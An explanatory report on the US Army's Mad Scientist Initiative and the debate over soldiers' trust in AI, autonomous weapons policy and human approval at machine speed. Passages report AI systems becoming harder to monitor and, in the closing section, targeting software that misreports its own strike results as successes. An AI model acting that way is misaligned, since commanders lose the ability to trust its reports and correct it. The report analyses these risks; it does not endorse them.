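# The US Army's Mad Scientist Initiative on human-machine teaming and trust in AI

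## What is the Mad Scientist Initiative, and whose views does it publish?

The Mad Scientist Initiative is a US Army programme that collects ideas about future war, many of them from people outside the Army. The intelligence staff (G-2) of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) relaunched it in 2015 after an earlier run in the 2000s. It publishes a blog, the Mad Scientist Laboratory, and an interview podcast, The Convergence, and it runs conferences, contests and calls for papers. One recurring subject is how soldiers should work with artificial intelligence, including how far to trust it and how much of a decision to leave to it when it is faster than they are. The contributors disagree with one another, and most do not speak for the Army.

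### Two starts

Accounts differ on when the initiative began. Lee Grubbs, who directed it in early 2018, said in GovCIO Media's *Who Are the Army's Mad Scientists?* that it first ran from 2000 to 2010 and that constant deployments to Iraq and Afghanistan ended it. Luke Shabro, a deputy director, said on the podcast of the defence intelligence company Janes that it started in the mid-2000s. Both men date the relaunch to 2015.

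Shabro also said that the first version drew mostly on government people, from NASA's Langley Research Center, the intelligence agencies and the FBI, at a time when roadside bombs were the pressing problem. Then Russia moved into Crimea and eastern Ukraine, war spread in Syria, and rivalry between large states returned. Shabro credits Tom Greco with the idea of reviving the programme and opening it to outsiders. The idea drew on a warning from the 9/11 Commission, which had listed a "failure of imagination" among the government's faults.

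The Association of the United States Army (AUSA) gave much the same reason in *The Mad Scientist Initiative* (2016), saying that non-traditional partners help an organisation overcome its blind spots, groupthink and habit of planning only for events it has already seen. Grubbs said more bluntly that most of the knowledge the Army needs lies outside the Department of Defense. He had a team of five to gather it.

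### How an idea moves through the programme

Grubbs gave the example of Army bases. The Army had asked his team how its installations would support a war fought between 2030 and 2050. The team used smart cities as an analogy, invited engineers and security specialists to a conference in 2017, put out a "call for ideas" on future installations, and planned a second conference for June 2018. He expected the year's work to produce an investment framework and some pilot projects.

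Army Mad Scientist has issued calls for ideas, which are themed requests for short papers. One call, on learning and the skills people will need in 2050, set a limit of 3,500 words and offered publication in a journal or a speaking slot at a conference. The conferences were by invitation, with about 125 people in the room, but they were unclassified, so the team streamed them to an average of 500 more. The team then published the results on its blog, which was two months old when Grubbs gave his interview. He wanted to use the blog for crowdsourcing and peer review as well as announcements.

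The titles of the blog's posts show this cycle. In a list of the blog's old addresses on a UCSB server, post 139 is named after a conference on disruption, and post 142 is titled as ten takeaways from it. Post 114 is named after a 2019 science fiction contest, and post 154 is titled as takeaways from the contest. The podcast first appeared in post 203, and its episode notes have been published as posts ever since. Speaking to Suits (2019) for *Mad Scientist initiative helps illustrate 'realm of the possible'*, Allison Winer, then deputy director of engagement, defended the fiction as a kind of forecasting.

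According to TRADOC's *Insights from 2015 Mad Scientist Conferences*, the programme's findings inform the Army's concept documents and the commanding general's yearly recommendations on science spending. Their influence is hard to judge because nearly every account of it comes from the Army or its supporters.

### Georgia Tech, March 2017

The initiative held a conference on robotics and AI at Georgia Tech on 7 and 8 March 2017. Grubbs said he went there because that was where the experts were. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Georgia Tech Hosts Mad Scientists for U.S. Army Symposium* (2017) reported more than 100 people in attendance, some from NATO and South Korea, and more than 200 watching online at any given time. The speakers included university roboticists, the Army's own scientists and a terrorism researcher from the University of Maryland. The event also had a robotics "petting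 zoo" and a demonstration of IBM's Watson, which gives some idea of what "AI" meant to that audience. Watson parsed ordinary English and detected the sentiment behind it.

The Army released its strategy on robotic and autonomous systems on the second day. Kimmons (2017), in *'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots*, reported the main predictions: by 2025, foot patrols would have robots to carry their rucksacks and drones to warn of nearby enemies, and by 2040, there would be autonomous systems throughout the force. Augustus Fountain, a deputy chief scientist, complained at the conference that algorithms lacked funding because they were not "very sexy". Robert Sadowski, the Army's chief roboticist, said that humans would stay in charge of any decision to kill and that there would be no "unmanned Terminator robots roaming around on the battlefield", an assurance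 that later contributors would test.

Ten months later, the U.S. Army (2018) summed up the conference as finding that AI and humans "must co-evolve" and that people teamed with AI would be the best form of general intelligence available to a commander. It also credited the 2017 conferences with helping to develop its robotics and autonomy strategy. If that strategy is the document of 8 March, the Georgia Tech meeting can hardly have shaped it, because the Army published the document while the meeting was still going on. Earlier events are more likely to have done so, since TRADOC's *Mad Scientist Initiative* (2018), which seems to date from 2016, already lists robotics among the strategies the programme had informed.

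### Who runs it now, and who is speaking

In 2019 the initiative sat within both TRADOC and Army Futures Command, as Winer told Suits. It now belongs to the G-2 of the Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), TRADOC's successor. Small Wars Journal's *First Runners-up for the Mad Scientist CALLING ALL CREATORS Multi-Media Contest* (2026) reprints an editor's note that lists T2COM G-2 staff as the judges, but then directs readers to "the Army War College's Mad Scientist Blog". That label is wrong, since the blog is on T2COM's domain and its menu links to T2COM G-2 material. The War College has a page about the initiative in its news archive, but the page is TRADOC's 2018 text, under TRADOC's name.

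Three posts from the autumn of 2026 show the range of authors. Dorsel "Flip" Boyer, who wrote *Sabotage as a Service* (2026), is an analyst on the T2COM G-2 staff, although the editor introduces him as a "guest blogger". Stefan Banach, a retired colonel who wants an international convention on non-kinetic war, wrote *Non-Kinetic Warfare and a Way Ahead* (2026). James Giordano and Elise Annett wrote *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026), on AI and command. The byline on all three names Kunal Chauhan, who posted them, so readers have to check the editor's note to see who wrote each one.

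The notes to Army Mad Scientist's *Do Androids Dream of Electric War* (2025), a podcast episode on autonomous weapons, end with a disclaimer that the views "do not necessarily reflect" those of the Department of Defense, the Army, Army Futures Command or TRADOC. The initiative also invites disagreement. The stated purpose of Army Mad Scientist's *The Convergence* includes "a challenging of assumptions", and Grubbs told GovCIO Media that he encouraged ideas that differed from his own team's. He was also toying with the idea of a resident contrarian for the blog.

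So a post is neither doctrine, which is the Army's approved guidance on how its units fight, nor policy, which is a binding instruction from an authorized official. Government authors who answered the call on learning needed clearance from public affairs and security officers, but those officers check whether a text may be released, not whether the Army agrees with it. Selection also favors the unusual. The judges of the 2025–26 multimedia contest scored entries partly on whether they were "edgy". An idea that appears often on the blog may be one that the Army has adopted, or one that the editors think it has neglected. A scenario is not a forecast either. Shabro told Janes that he tries to describe the future environment and refuses to make point predictions about it.

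### Teams, loops and machine speed

Human-machine teaming means dividing a military task between people and AI or robotic systems that work on it together. An early Army case, which AUSA described in 2016, paired Apache helicopters with Gray Eagle or Shadow drones. The ambition has since grown. The US military wants intelligent machines as "trusted partners" and not only as tools, according to *Trusted Partners*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Calling a machine a partner implies more trust than dividing a task with it requires.

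Most of the vocabulary in this debate comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who described combat decisions as an OODA loop, a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. For example, a drone searching a road observes a vehicle through its camera. Orienting means working out whether the vehicle is a tank or a tractor, whose it is, and who is standing beside it. A person or a machine then decides whether to strike the vehicle, follow it or leave it alone, and acts on that decision. By then the vehicle has moved, and the cycle starts again.

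A person can stand in three places relative to this loop.

| Position | What happens when the drone finds the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The drone tracks the vehicle but cannot fire until a person approves |
| Human on the loop | The drone fires by itself unless the person watching stops it |
| Human out of the loop | The drone selects and attacks the vehicle, and nobody can intervene in time |

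Labels such as "human in the loop" apply to individual actions rather than whole machines. A drone may choose its search path without approval but need approval to shoot, so the label means little unless the writer names the action.

Machine speed means that computers sense, decide and act too fast for a person to check each step. In *The Evolution of the Loop*, Giordano and Annett find AI at work in all four of Boyd's stages. Persistent sensors observe, software fuses the data and picks out patterns, predictive models inform the choice, and more or less autonomous systems carry it out. They call the result "cognitive compression", in which the time between sensing and action shrinks until a person can no longer usefully step in. Suppose the drone fires three seconds after it identifies the vehicle, but the operator needs eight seconds to study the image and press stop. The operator is meant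 to be on the loop but is in practice out of it, because the drone fires before they can stop it. Much of the later argument, from the Man-Machine Rules of post 106 onward, is about what to do when people have too little time to step in.

"Autonomous" is also hard to define. Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University, the guest on the 2025 episode from Army Mad Scientist, distinguishes it from "automated". His coffee maker is automated because it brews at six when he sets it for six. An autonomous system can behave in a range of ways and is harder to predict. Bailey considers a gun that fires at anything inside a box drawn by a commander to be only automated, because the gun does not judge what should be a target.

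### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, uses a different definition. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Bailey's gun might well count as autonomous under this definition, which depends on whether an operator intervenes again and not on whether the weapon is predictable.

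Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the directive on 21 November 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, in the wording that Army Mad Scientist quotes. This does not require a human in the loop. On a natural reading, a commander could satisfy it by setting the area, hours and type of target beforehand, even if nobody approves each shot, though what level is "appropriate" depends on the case.

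AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI rules, also lists requirements for testing and for people to be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. According to the Pentagon's announcement on the DoD ManTech site, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment, unless it fits a specific exemption. Breaking Defense reported that the deputy secretary can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need". In the same article, it interpreted one Pentagon statement to mean that either no programme had yet triggered the review or any that did had received a waiver, but it found later statements more ambiguous.

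None of this bans autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and that the new text was not a major policy change. The notes to the Bailey episode quote a primer written for Congress that makes the same point. The primer adds that the United States is not known to have such weapons in its inventory.

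On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The deadline was 3 September, but the January 2023 version is the latest that can be confirmed. The memorandum followed a public dispute in February and March, when the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

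Definitions will likely be the hard part of rewriting the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS would go further and treat the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive could then cover software that picks out vehicles for a commander to look at, even if a soldier still fires the weapon.

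## How much should soldiers trust an autonomous system?

Soldiers should rely on an autonomous system as much as its performance in the task and conditions at hand justifies. Researchers call this calibrated trust. A squad that trusts its scout robot too little leaves it in the truck and sends a soldier to look around the corner instead, while one that trusts it too much walks around the corner because the robot reported nothing there. Post 56 on the Mad Scientist Laboratory is titled "An Appropriate Level of Trust". Ososky, Schuster and colleagues similarly argued in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* that trust in a robot teammate must be "appropriately calibrated". CSET's *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams* says that safe and ethical use depends largely on soldiers having the "proper degree of trust".

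Trust in this sense is partly a feeling and partly a habit, and the two may not match. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* cited a survey in which 82 percent of Americans were at least as wary of AI as excited about it, at a time when more Americans than ever were using it in their phones and cars.

Two older experiments suggest opposite conclusions, probably for this reason. Researchers at Georgia Tech, partly funded by the Air Force according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, tested whether people would follow a robot meant to guide them out of a building in an emergency. The World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) reported that people followed it even when its behaviour should have put them off. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said people seemed to believe that such robots "would never make mistakes".

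The other experiment, described in the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), found that distrust persisted after a robot stopped making errors. Participants watched a simulated squad and its small robot move along a training course. Those who saw the robot make an error kept rating it as less reliable, and their ratings recovered only slowly. Hearing the robot's reasoning did not restore their trust. But these participants were rating a robot that somebody else had to work with, whereas the Georgia Tech researchers watched what people did. Ratings might not predict behavior, since a soldier could rate a robot as unreliable and still follow it out of a burning building.

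### The cadets and the yellow robot

At West Point, researchers gave a four-legged robot called Spot to platoons on a summer exercise, with a couple of minutes' explanation and no orders to use it. Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira described the results for the Modern War Institute. Spot's arrival produced "dozens of eye rolls". About three-quarters of the 357 cadets had never trained with a robot, and most thought of robots more as tools than as teammates.

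Whether the platoons came to rely on Spot depended on the mission. Some platoons had to raid a group of buildings. Some of these ignored Spot, but many sent it ahead to scout and then to clear rooms, and relied on it by the end. Other platoons had to hike through thick woods to attack a vehicle. They were more enthusiastic at first (one cadet compared Spot to the Terminator), but abandoned it because it was loud, slow and bad on rough ground.

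The cadets seem to have calibrated their trust, since they trusted the same robot where it helped and stopped using it where it didn't. However, a researcher was secretly steering Spot while the cadets believed it was responding to their spoken commands. The robot's noise and slowness were real, but a person made its decisions. The exercise therefore shows how quickly young soldiers change their minds about a machine, but it provides little evidence about whether they would notice bad judgment in a truly autonomous one.

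### Will younger soldiers trust AI more?

Nearly all of those cadets were between 19 and 21, so the eye-rolling fits poorly with the claim in post 461, "Gen Z is Likely to Build Trusting Relationships with AI". Colonel Derek Baird wrote the post as a student at the Army War College, and the blog published it on 21 September 2023. It comes from a longer report by Flott, Baird and colleagues (2023), written to answer questions from the Army's intelligence chief about how analysts aged 18 to 22 handle information.

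Baird estimates a 55 to 70 percent chance that Generation Z will trust AI more than earlier generations do. He reasons that people who have always had information at hand are comfortable with new technology, which makes them readier to trust AI and so to use it more. His main evidence is a five-country study from the University of Queensland in which 34 percent of Generation Z trusted AI, compared with 24 percent of baby boomers. He adds that people's trust in talking assistants lasts longer because they treat them as human, and he cites a forecast that half of knowledge workers would use one daily by 2025.

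The Queensland gap is real but modest, and two-thirds of the younger group still do not trust AI. Baird's other figure, that over 70 percent of Generation Z expect AI to have a positive impact on the world, is weaker because one of the two pages he links for it is a press release about consumers and their customer experience. None of the evidence concerns soldiers or weapons, and Baird claims only moderate confidence.

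Later evidence mostly goes against him. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* compared four generations using the same kind of chatbot and found that Generation Z gave it lower ratings for trust and accuracy and saw it as less human. Gallup polling reported in Axios' *Gen Z fears (and loves) AI* (2026) found that 22 percent of Generation Z were excited about AI, down 14 points in a year, while the share who were angry about it rose to 31 percent. Excitement is not the same as trust, and people may keep using something that annoys them, but growing up with a technology does not seem to guarantee trust in it.

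Even if Baird is right, more trust would be good only if the systems deserved it. The blog's editors warn in their introduction, reprinted in *The U.S. Army's Mad Scientist Lab Looks At The Issue Of Trust* (2023), that adversaries could treat soldiers' dependence on AI as "an additional attack surface", for example by corrupting the data that a system learns from. Baird lists reliability and transparency among the obstacles to trustworthy AI, but he spends little time on how a soldier would tell whether a system deserved trust. Flott and colleagues come closer to addressing this elsewhere in the report, where they expect future users to trust the technology but doubt the information they get through it.

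### Bailey's argument from unpredictability

Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University thinks the problem starts before soldiers use the system. He told Army Mad Scientist in August 2025 that the way the military buys equipment assumes it will perform reliably and predictably in different environments, so equipment that works on the test range should also work in the field.

An engineer can check that assumption for a simple statistical model. If the model is a straight line fitted to data on a truck's load and fuel use, the slope is the extra fuel burned for each added tonne, and the engineer can ask whether that figure will hold in the mountains. A neural network also fits a function to data, but the function may have billions of parameters with no known physical meaning. So nobody can guarantee that the network will behave the same way in a new place, and it may do things that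 nobody could have predicted from its inputs.

From there Bailey moves to what researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to make a system act on human expectations and values. That is very hard to ensure for a system whose workings nobody can explain. And if people can't align it, they will find it harder to keep it under control, which matters most in weapons. (He also has a moral objection to machines deciding who dies, but this argument doesn't need it.)

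The early steps of Bailey's argument are the strongest. Testers can measure how often a network fails without knowing why, but a commander needs more than that error rate. It holds for the conditions in which they measured it, and without an explanation they can't tell which changes in conditions will matter. The network might work in snow but fail on a new paint colour. The last step is weaker, because an operator can switch off a machine that they don't understand if they notice the failure in time. Bailey's argument about losing control is therefore strongest where failures are fast or hard to see.

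Failures may also be getting harder to see. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that tests of AI systems before release indicate a weakening of several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour.

To address these problems, Bailey would start with low-risk uses, such as helping analysts sort large amounts of data while a person checks the results. Mistakes there do little harm, and the force can learn from them what AI gets wrong. He says you wouldn't give a calculator to someone who knows no arithmetic, and he wants AI users to know their subject too, because only people who do can spot a false answer.

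Bailey's third remedy concerns procurement. The military tracks a technology's readiness on a scale that runs from laboratory research to deployment, and technologies normally only move up it. One of his students has worked on a version for AI that accounts for explainability and alignment, and that lets a system move back down when its context changes. A drone that had qualified for deployment in the desert might return to field testing when its unit moved to a northern forest. This is the most useful of the three ideas but also the least convenient, because a commander could lose approval to use a system just as the unit ships out. Bailey did not say who would order a system back to an earlier stage, or how much its context would have to change first.

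### Fifty-nine alerts

A constructed example shows how much a change of scene can matter even if the machine itself performs exactly as it did in tests. A drone carries a detector that looks for enemy vehicles. It has 95 percent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95 percent of the targets it sees, and a 5 percent false alarm rate, meaning that it also flags 5 percent of everything else. It flies over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. On average, this happens:

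| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other objects | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 alerts, or about 16 percent, are real. The detector still classifies 950 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so its maker can truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy. That number is nearly useless to a soldier looking at an alert. A broken detector that never alerted would be 99 percent accurate, because only 10 of the 1,000 objects should trigger an alert.

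If the same detector scans a tank park where 500 of the 1,000 objects are targets, it flags 475 of them and 25 other objects, so 95 percent of its alerts are real. The share is higher only because targets are more common. A test range is also likely to have many targets, which would lead its crew to overestimate how often alerts are real in places where targets are rarer.

For the thinly scattered targets, the soldier should doubt an alert, which is wrong five times out of six, but can rely heavily on the absence of one, which is wrong about once in 1,900 objects. Trust should also depend on what follows the alert. If a person takes a minute to look at each one, the crew spends an hour to find nine or ten vehicles among 1,000 objects, which is a good use of time. If the drone fires on each alert, it hits about 50 things that are not targets. To make 90 percent of alerts real without losing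 sensitivity, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

### What soldiers told the Armaments Center

Brookings' *Trust but verify* reported experimental evidence that service members can be sceptical of working beside AI, contrary to what some US military concepts assume. For two studies from the Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey, researchers asked soldiers about armed drones and robots, in many cases after the soldiers had used them.

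For a Pentagon-sponsored centre on measuring calibrated trust, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied 114 soldiers across six kinds of event in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*. The events included a tabletop wargame with 13 soldiers, a virtual environment, mock battles and live firing. The researchers gave soldiers questionnaires, in several events both before and after training, and attached cameras and recorders to their kit. In one live event, they assigned soldiers to groups for which the drone worked more or less well. A test of calibration needs this difference because trust should fall where performance does. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it finished a round of practice.

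The paper reports on the questionnaire but gives no trust scores, so it doesn't show whether trust fell. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, found four such groups. Three made sense: whether the device works and follows the plan, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth consisted of favourable questions about trust, but the answers ran opposite to what was expected. The researchers concluded that the survey might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. This may make it harder for the Army to calibrate trust soon.

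For the second study, *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 130 soldiers, mostly American, between December 2023 and September 2024. They used four questionnaires, answered by 88, 140, 22 and 10 people. Some respondents would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, some wanted a person to give permission or pull the trigger, and some would let the AI identify and engage targets on its own. Respondents were generally happier with AI for surveillance and detection, which fits Bailey's advice to begin with low-risk work. They expected the machines to make units more lethal and more likely to survive, but did not regard them as teammates or "battle buddies", which gives little support to the idea of trusting relationships between soldiers and machines. The researchers collected too little data on respondents' ages to compare generations.

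In free-text answers, soldiers wanted at least 90 percent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted no chance of friendly fire. Two of the questionnaires asked how high an AI's stated confidence would have to be before the soldier acted. Very few people answered, and their average was 70 to 80 percent. Such thresholds are useful only if the stated confidence matches how often the machine is right. The detector in the example, trained on the crowded tank park, could label its alerts "95 percent confident" and then be right 16 percent of the time over open country.

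The respondents seem to have shared Bailey's view that a good test result does not transfer well to other conditions. They asked for past success and failure rates in similar missions, tests by disinterested outsiders in bad conditions, and the experience of soldiers who had used the system. They also wanted emergency stops. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) quotes one piece of guidance to the engineers: "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". However, the researchers admit that the survey failed to separate semi-autonomous from fully autonomous systems and that some answers were abstract speculation.

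### Pfaff's reply: fit before reliability

Anthony Pfaff, who directs strategic research at the Army War College, thinks this whole discussion overemphasizes reliability. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) accepts reliability as a standard for software that identifies vehicles, because people can check the answer and retrain the model if it was wrong. But nobody can check in advance a forecast of what the enemy will do, or a plan of the kind that AI tools now offer commanders. Even the outcome may not show whether the advice was sound, since the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a coincidence in the data can work.

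He also argues, following the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention and their own skills decay. In a hypothetical example, one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and its wary operator catches 95 of them, so five get through. A more reliable system makes only 10 errors, but its operator has stopped checking, so all 10 get through. If the second system had made only three errors, fewer would have got through than with the first, even with no one checking. Greater reliability therefore doesn't always make the team perform worse, and the effect has to be tested for.

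Pfaff would judge people and machines as a team by their "cognitive fit" with the environment. He asks whether the team picks up the relevant facts and presents them clearly, reaches plausible explanations, and revises them as results come in. Commanders would repeat these questions in every decision cycle and watch for drift. The soldiers in the Armaments Center survey did something similar when they judged the whole weapon, including its battery, and not just its AI.

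The idea is sound, but it separates reliability from fit too sharply. The 59 alerts came from the kind of classifier for which Pfaff thinks reliability is good enough, yet the answer there also depended on the environment. Judging fit still requires error rates, because a staff can tell whether its picture of the battlefield is drifting only by counting how often that picture was wrong. Pfaff does not say how poor the fit must be before a commander should not use a system. He remarks that predators need not catch all the prey they chase, only enough to survive. That is a reasonable standard for guesses about enemy intentions, but the soldiers who asked for no chance of friendly fire would not accept it for a weapon.

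## Must a human take part in each decision when machines are faster?

The case for letting weapons act without a person's approval rests mostly on speed:

1. In a fight, the side that decides and acts faster wins.
2. Waiting for a person to approve each action makes a side slower.
3. So a side that wants to win must give up approval, or do the approving before the fight begins.

The conclusion covers two different policies. A force can give up human approval and leave the choice of targets to the machine, or it can have a commander approve beforehand where, when and at what the machine may fire.

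### Keeley's policies

In *A Revolution in Military Affairs versus "Evolution"*, written for the initiative's call for papers on very large cities, Keeley (2016) argued that human approval should come earlier. He described commanders in a bunker war room who receive data from everywhere and allocate their forces, and called this "an obsolete picture of the future" because people still make all the critical decisions.

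In his alternative, people who understand the machines write policies, and the machines apply them during the fight. A policy assigns weights to measurable threats and opportunities. The machine uses the weights to work out whether to act, which option to take, or how much force to send to each place. After each mission, people review whether the weights were right and whether the enemy tricked the system, then revise the policy. An investigator could trace any action to a policy and to whoever wrote it.

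Keeley says that this keeps humans on the loop but out of the "real-time loop". By the usual definitions, they are out of the loop unless somebody can also stop the machine in time. Keeley recommends KEEL, software which his own company sells, and reports that a 13-year-old learned it in a few hours. Joel Lawton, replying to readers on the initiative's behalf, acknowledged that Keeley's article was "tailored to his company".

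Traceability is the best part of the proposal, but it does not extend to how a drone identifies its target. A policy can allow a drone to fire on tanks, but recognising a tank is now usually left to a neural network. Keeley himself distrusted neural networks because their decisions are hard to explain. The investigator might find that the drone followed its policy correctly but hit a tractor that it had misidentified as a tank.

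Piekarski, Sadler and colleagues (2016), in *Research and Vision for Intelligent Systems for 2025 and Beyond*, took a similar position three months later. They expected robots to make decisions "at rates beyond which a human can control them", but insisted that the robots would still be supervised. They were as concerned about the number of machines as about their speed. One operator can direct a few drones against a threat but not hundreds, so the operator would give a single order in ordinary language, such as to engage all incoming threats. That order leaves the machines to decide what counts as a threat. The researchers admitted that nobody was close to making a group of machines reliably follow a commander's preferences.

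### Thirty targets in two minutes

In a hypothetical example, drones report 30 possible targets that can be struck only within the next two minutes. One operator, who needs 20 seconds to check each alert, can check six in that time. Checking all 30 would take ten minutes.

Suppose that the alerts come from the detector in the earlier example, which was right about 16 percent of the time over open country and 95 percent of the time in a tank park. Suppose also that the operator takes the alerts in random order and never makes a mistake. On average, the drones hit the following:

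| Arrangement | Open country: targets | Open country: other objects | Tank park: targets | Tank park: other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each strike | 1.0 | 0 | 5.7 | 0 |
| A person can veto strikes | 4.8 | 20.1 | 28.5 | 1.2 |
| Limits in advance, no checks | 4.8 | 25.2 | 28.5 | 1.5 |

When the drones need approval to fire, a person has judged everything they hit, but 24 alerts expire unchecked. The drones therefore miss about four real targets in open country and 23 in the tank park. If the operator has a veto instead, they judge only six alerts, and the drones fire on the other 24 by default. In open country, this is not much better than having no operator.

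Where a commander sets limits and nobody checks each target, the only human judgment is the commander's choice of area, hours and type of target, made before anyone has seen the 30 objects. The table is based on limits loose enough to let all 30 through. Tighter limits could do much better. If the commander had allowed strikes only on a road closed to civilians, and six of the 30 alerts were on that road, the operator could check all six in time. Setting limits in advance can therefore be combined with approving each strike.

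The Army could also hire four more operators. Five people working at the same time would check all 30 alerts in two minutes. The speed argument tends to combine two separate problems. If there are too many alerts for one person, more people will help, although the cost rises with the number of drones. If a missile will arrive in ten seconds and a check takes 20, more operators won't help, and people can only exercise judgment beforehand.

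### Does the faster side win?

How much human approval slows a side down depends on how long its other steps take. If a drone takes ten minutes to find a vehicle and fly to it, a 20-second check adds about 3 percent. If the whole engagement lasts 30 seconds, the same check takes up two-thirds of it.

Speed is also not the only thing that wins fights. According to *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), military advantage has traditionally meant going through the OODA loop "more skillfully and rapidly" than the enemy. The argument for speed leaves out skill. In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, an essay for JAPCC, NATO's air power think tank, Daniels (2021) suggested that acting when one's own advantage is greatest may help more than acting sooner than the enemy. He also doubted that a model of one fighter pilot against another scales up to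 a whole operation, where many people go through their own loops at different speeds.

Boyd meant the loop to do more than speed up decisions. In a 1995 briefing quoted by HCSS (2025), a Dutch research centre, he called it an "evolving, open-ended" process that people need in order to comprehend and adapt to a changing reality. A 2026 article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, warned that the rush to act first may be dismantling the decision model that the original advantage depended on.

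The blog has also published a more general protest, "On Hype and Hyperwar" (post 134), by Collin Meisel and Jonathan Moyer of the University of Denver. "Hyperwar" is a name for war at machine speed. According to the Pardee Center's *On Hype and Hyperwar*, a short notice from their own institute, they urged readers to give up futurism inspired by science fiction and study measurable trends, such as shifts in population and wealth. Keeley's article would not meet that standard. He compares drones with bows, guns and radar, but gives no example of a battle or wargame in which one side won because its machines did not wait for approval.

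The claim is most plausible for defence against missiles and swarms, where even a good decision is useless if it comes too late. It is much weaker for a strike on a parked vehicle that will still be there in an hour.

### Hill and Gerras on the conveyor belt

Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, professors at the Army War College, go further than Keeley. They write for the college, not for the Mad Scientist Initiative. In the first article of a 2024 series, they argued that military AI was poised to make better decisions than even the most experienced commanders. On the War Room podcast, they called the "indispensable superiority of human intuition" a dangerous assumption. In a later episode, they concluded that "if we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose."

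Their best argument applies whether or not machines have better judgment. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024), Hill and Gerras recall an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. The belt speeds up, and she hides the ones she has missed in her mouth, blouse and hat. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster. Hill and Gerras expect officers in a fast chain of decisions to do much the same, because asking for help won't work when everyone is overwhelmed and giving up is alien to military culture.

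They predict three kinds of improvisation. The operator with 30 alerts could bundle them into six groups of five and approve each group, defer to the software and spend four seconds on each alert, or change the settings without permission so that the software asks about fewer strikes. In every case the work gets done on time, and the record may still show a human in the loop. The damage can also spread, because other parts of the system rely on settings and checks that no longer work as their designers intended.

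Hill and Gerras support this with reported testimony from Israeli intelligence officers who used a targeting system called Lavender in Gaza. One said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". This is good evidence that human approval can become a formality, but it gives little reason to think machine speed was the cause. Even 90 targets a day at 20 seconds each would take only half an hour. Another officer complained that 36,000 more targets were always waiting, so the pressure seems to have come from the length of the list rather than an immediate threat. Fifty analysts could have spent ten minutes on each of those targets and finished in 15 eight-hour days.

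*Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* makes a strong case against pretending that a person decides when they do not, but it does not show that the system would choose better targets without that person. Hill and Gerras think weapons that kill without human intervention are "probably inevitable" and say they take no pleasure in it, but an army that sets the pace of its own decisions can also slow them down.

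### Annett and Giordano's reply

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe much the same shift but draw the opposite conclusion. At low levels of autonomy, the software finds patterns and makes recommendations, and a person decides. As autonomy grows, the person becomes a supervisor. They keep the authority to decide, but the software has already ranked and filtered what they see, and they have less time to question it. With still more autonomy, human influence shifts to the people who design and authorise the system. Responsibility for a strike then becomes harder to assign, because designers, commanders and operators each had a part in it.

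Annett and Giordano worry most that the software may also report on its own results. Suppose the drones over open country hit 25 objects, 20 of them tractors and sheds, and the same detector then assesses the damage. It could log 25 destroyed vehicles, and the commander would see no reason to stop it. They call this an "illusion of precision and control". Keeley's machines would be vulnerable to it too, since he assumes that everything relevant can be measured, while Annett and Giordano fear that commanders will come to favour whatever is measurable.

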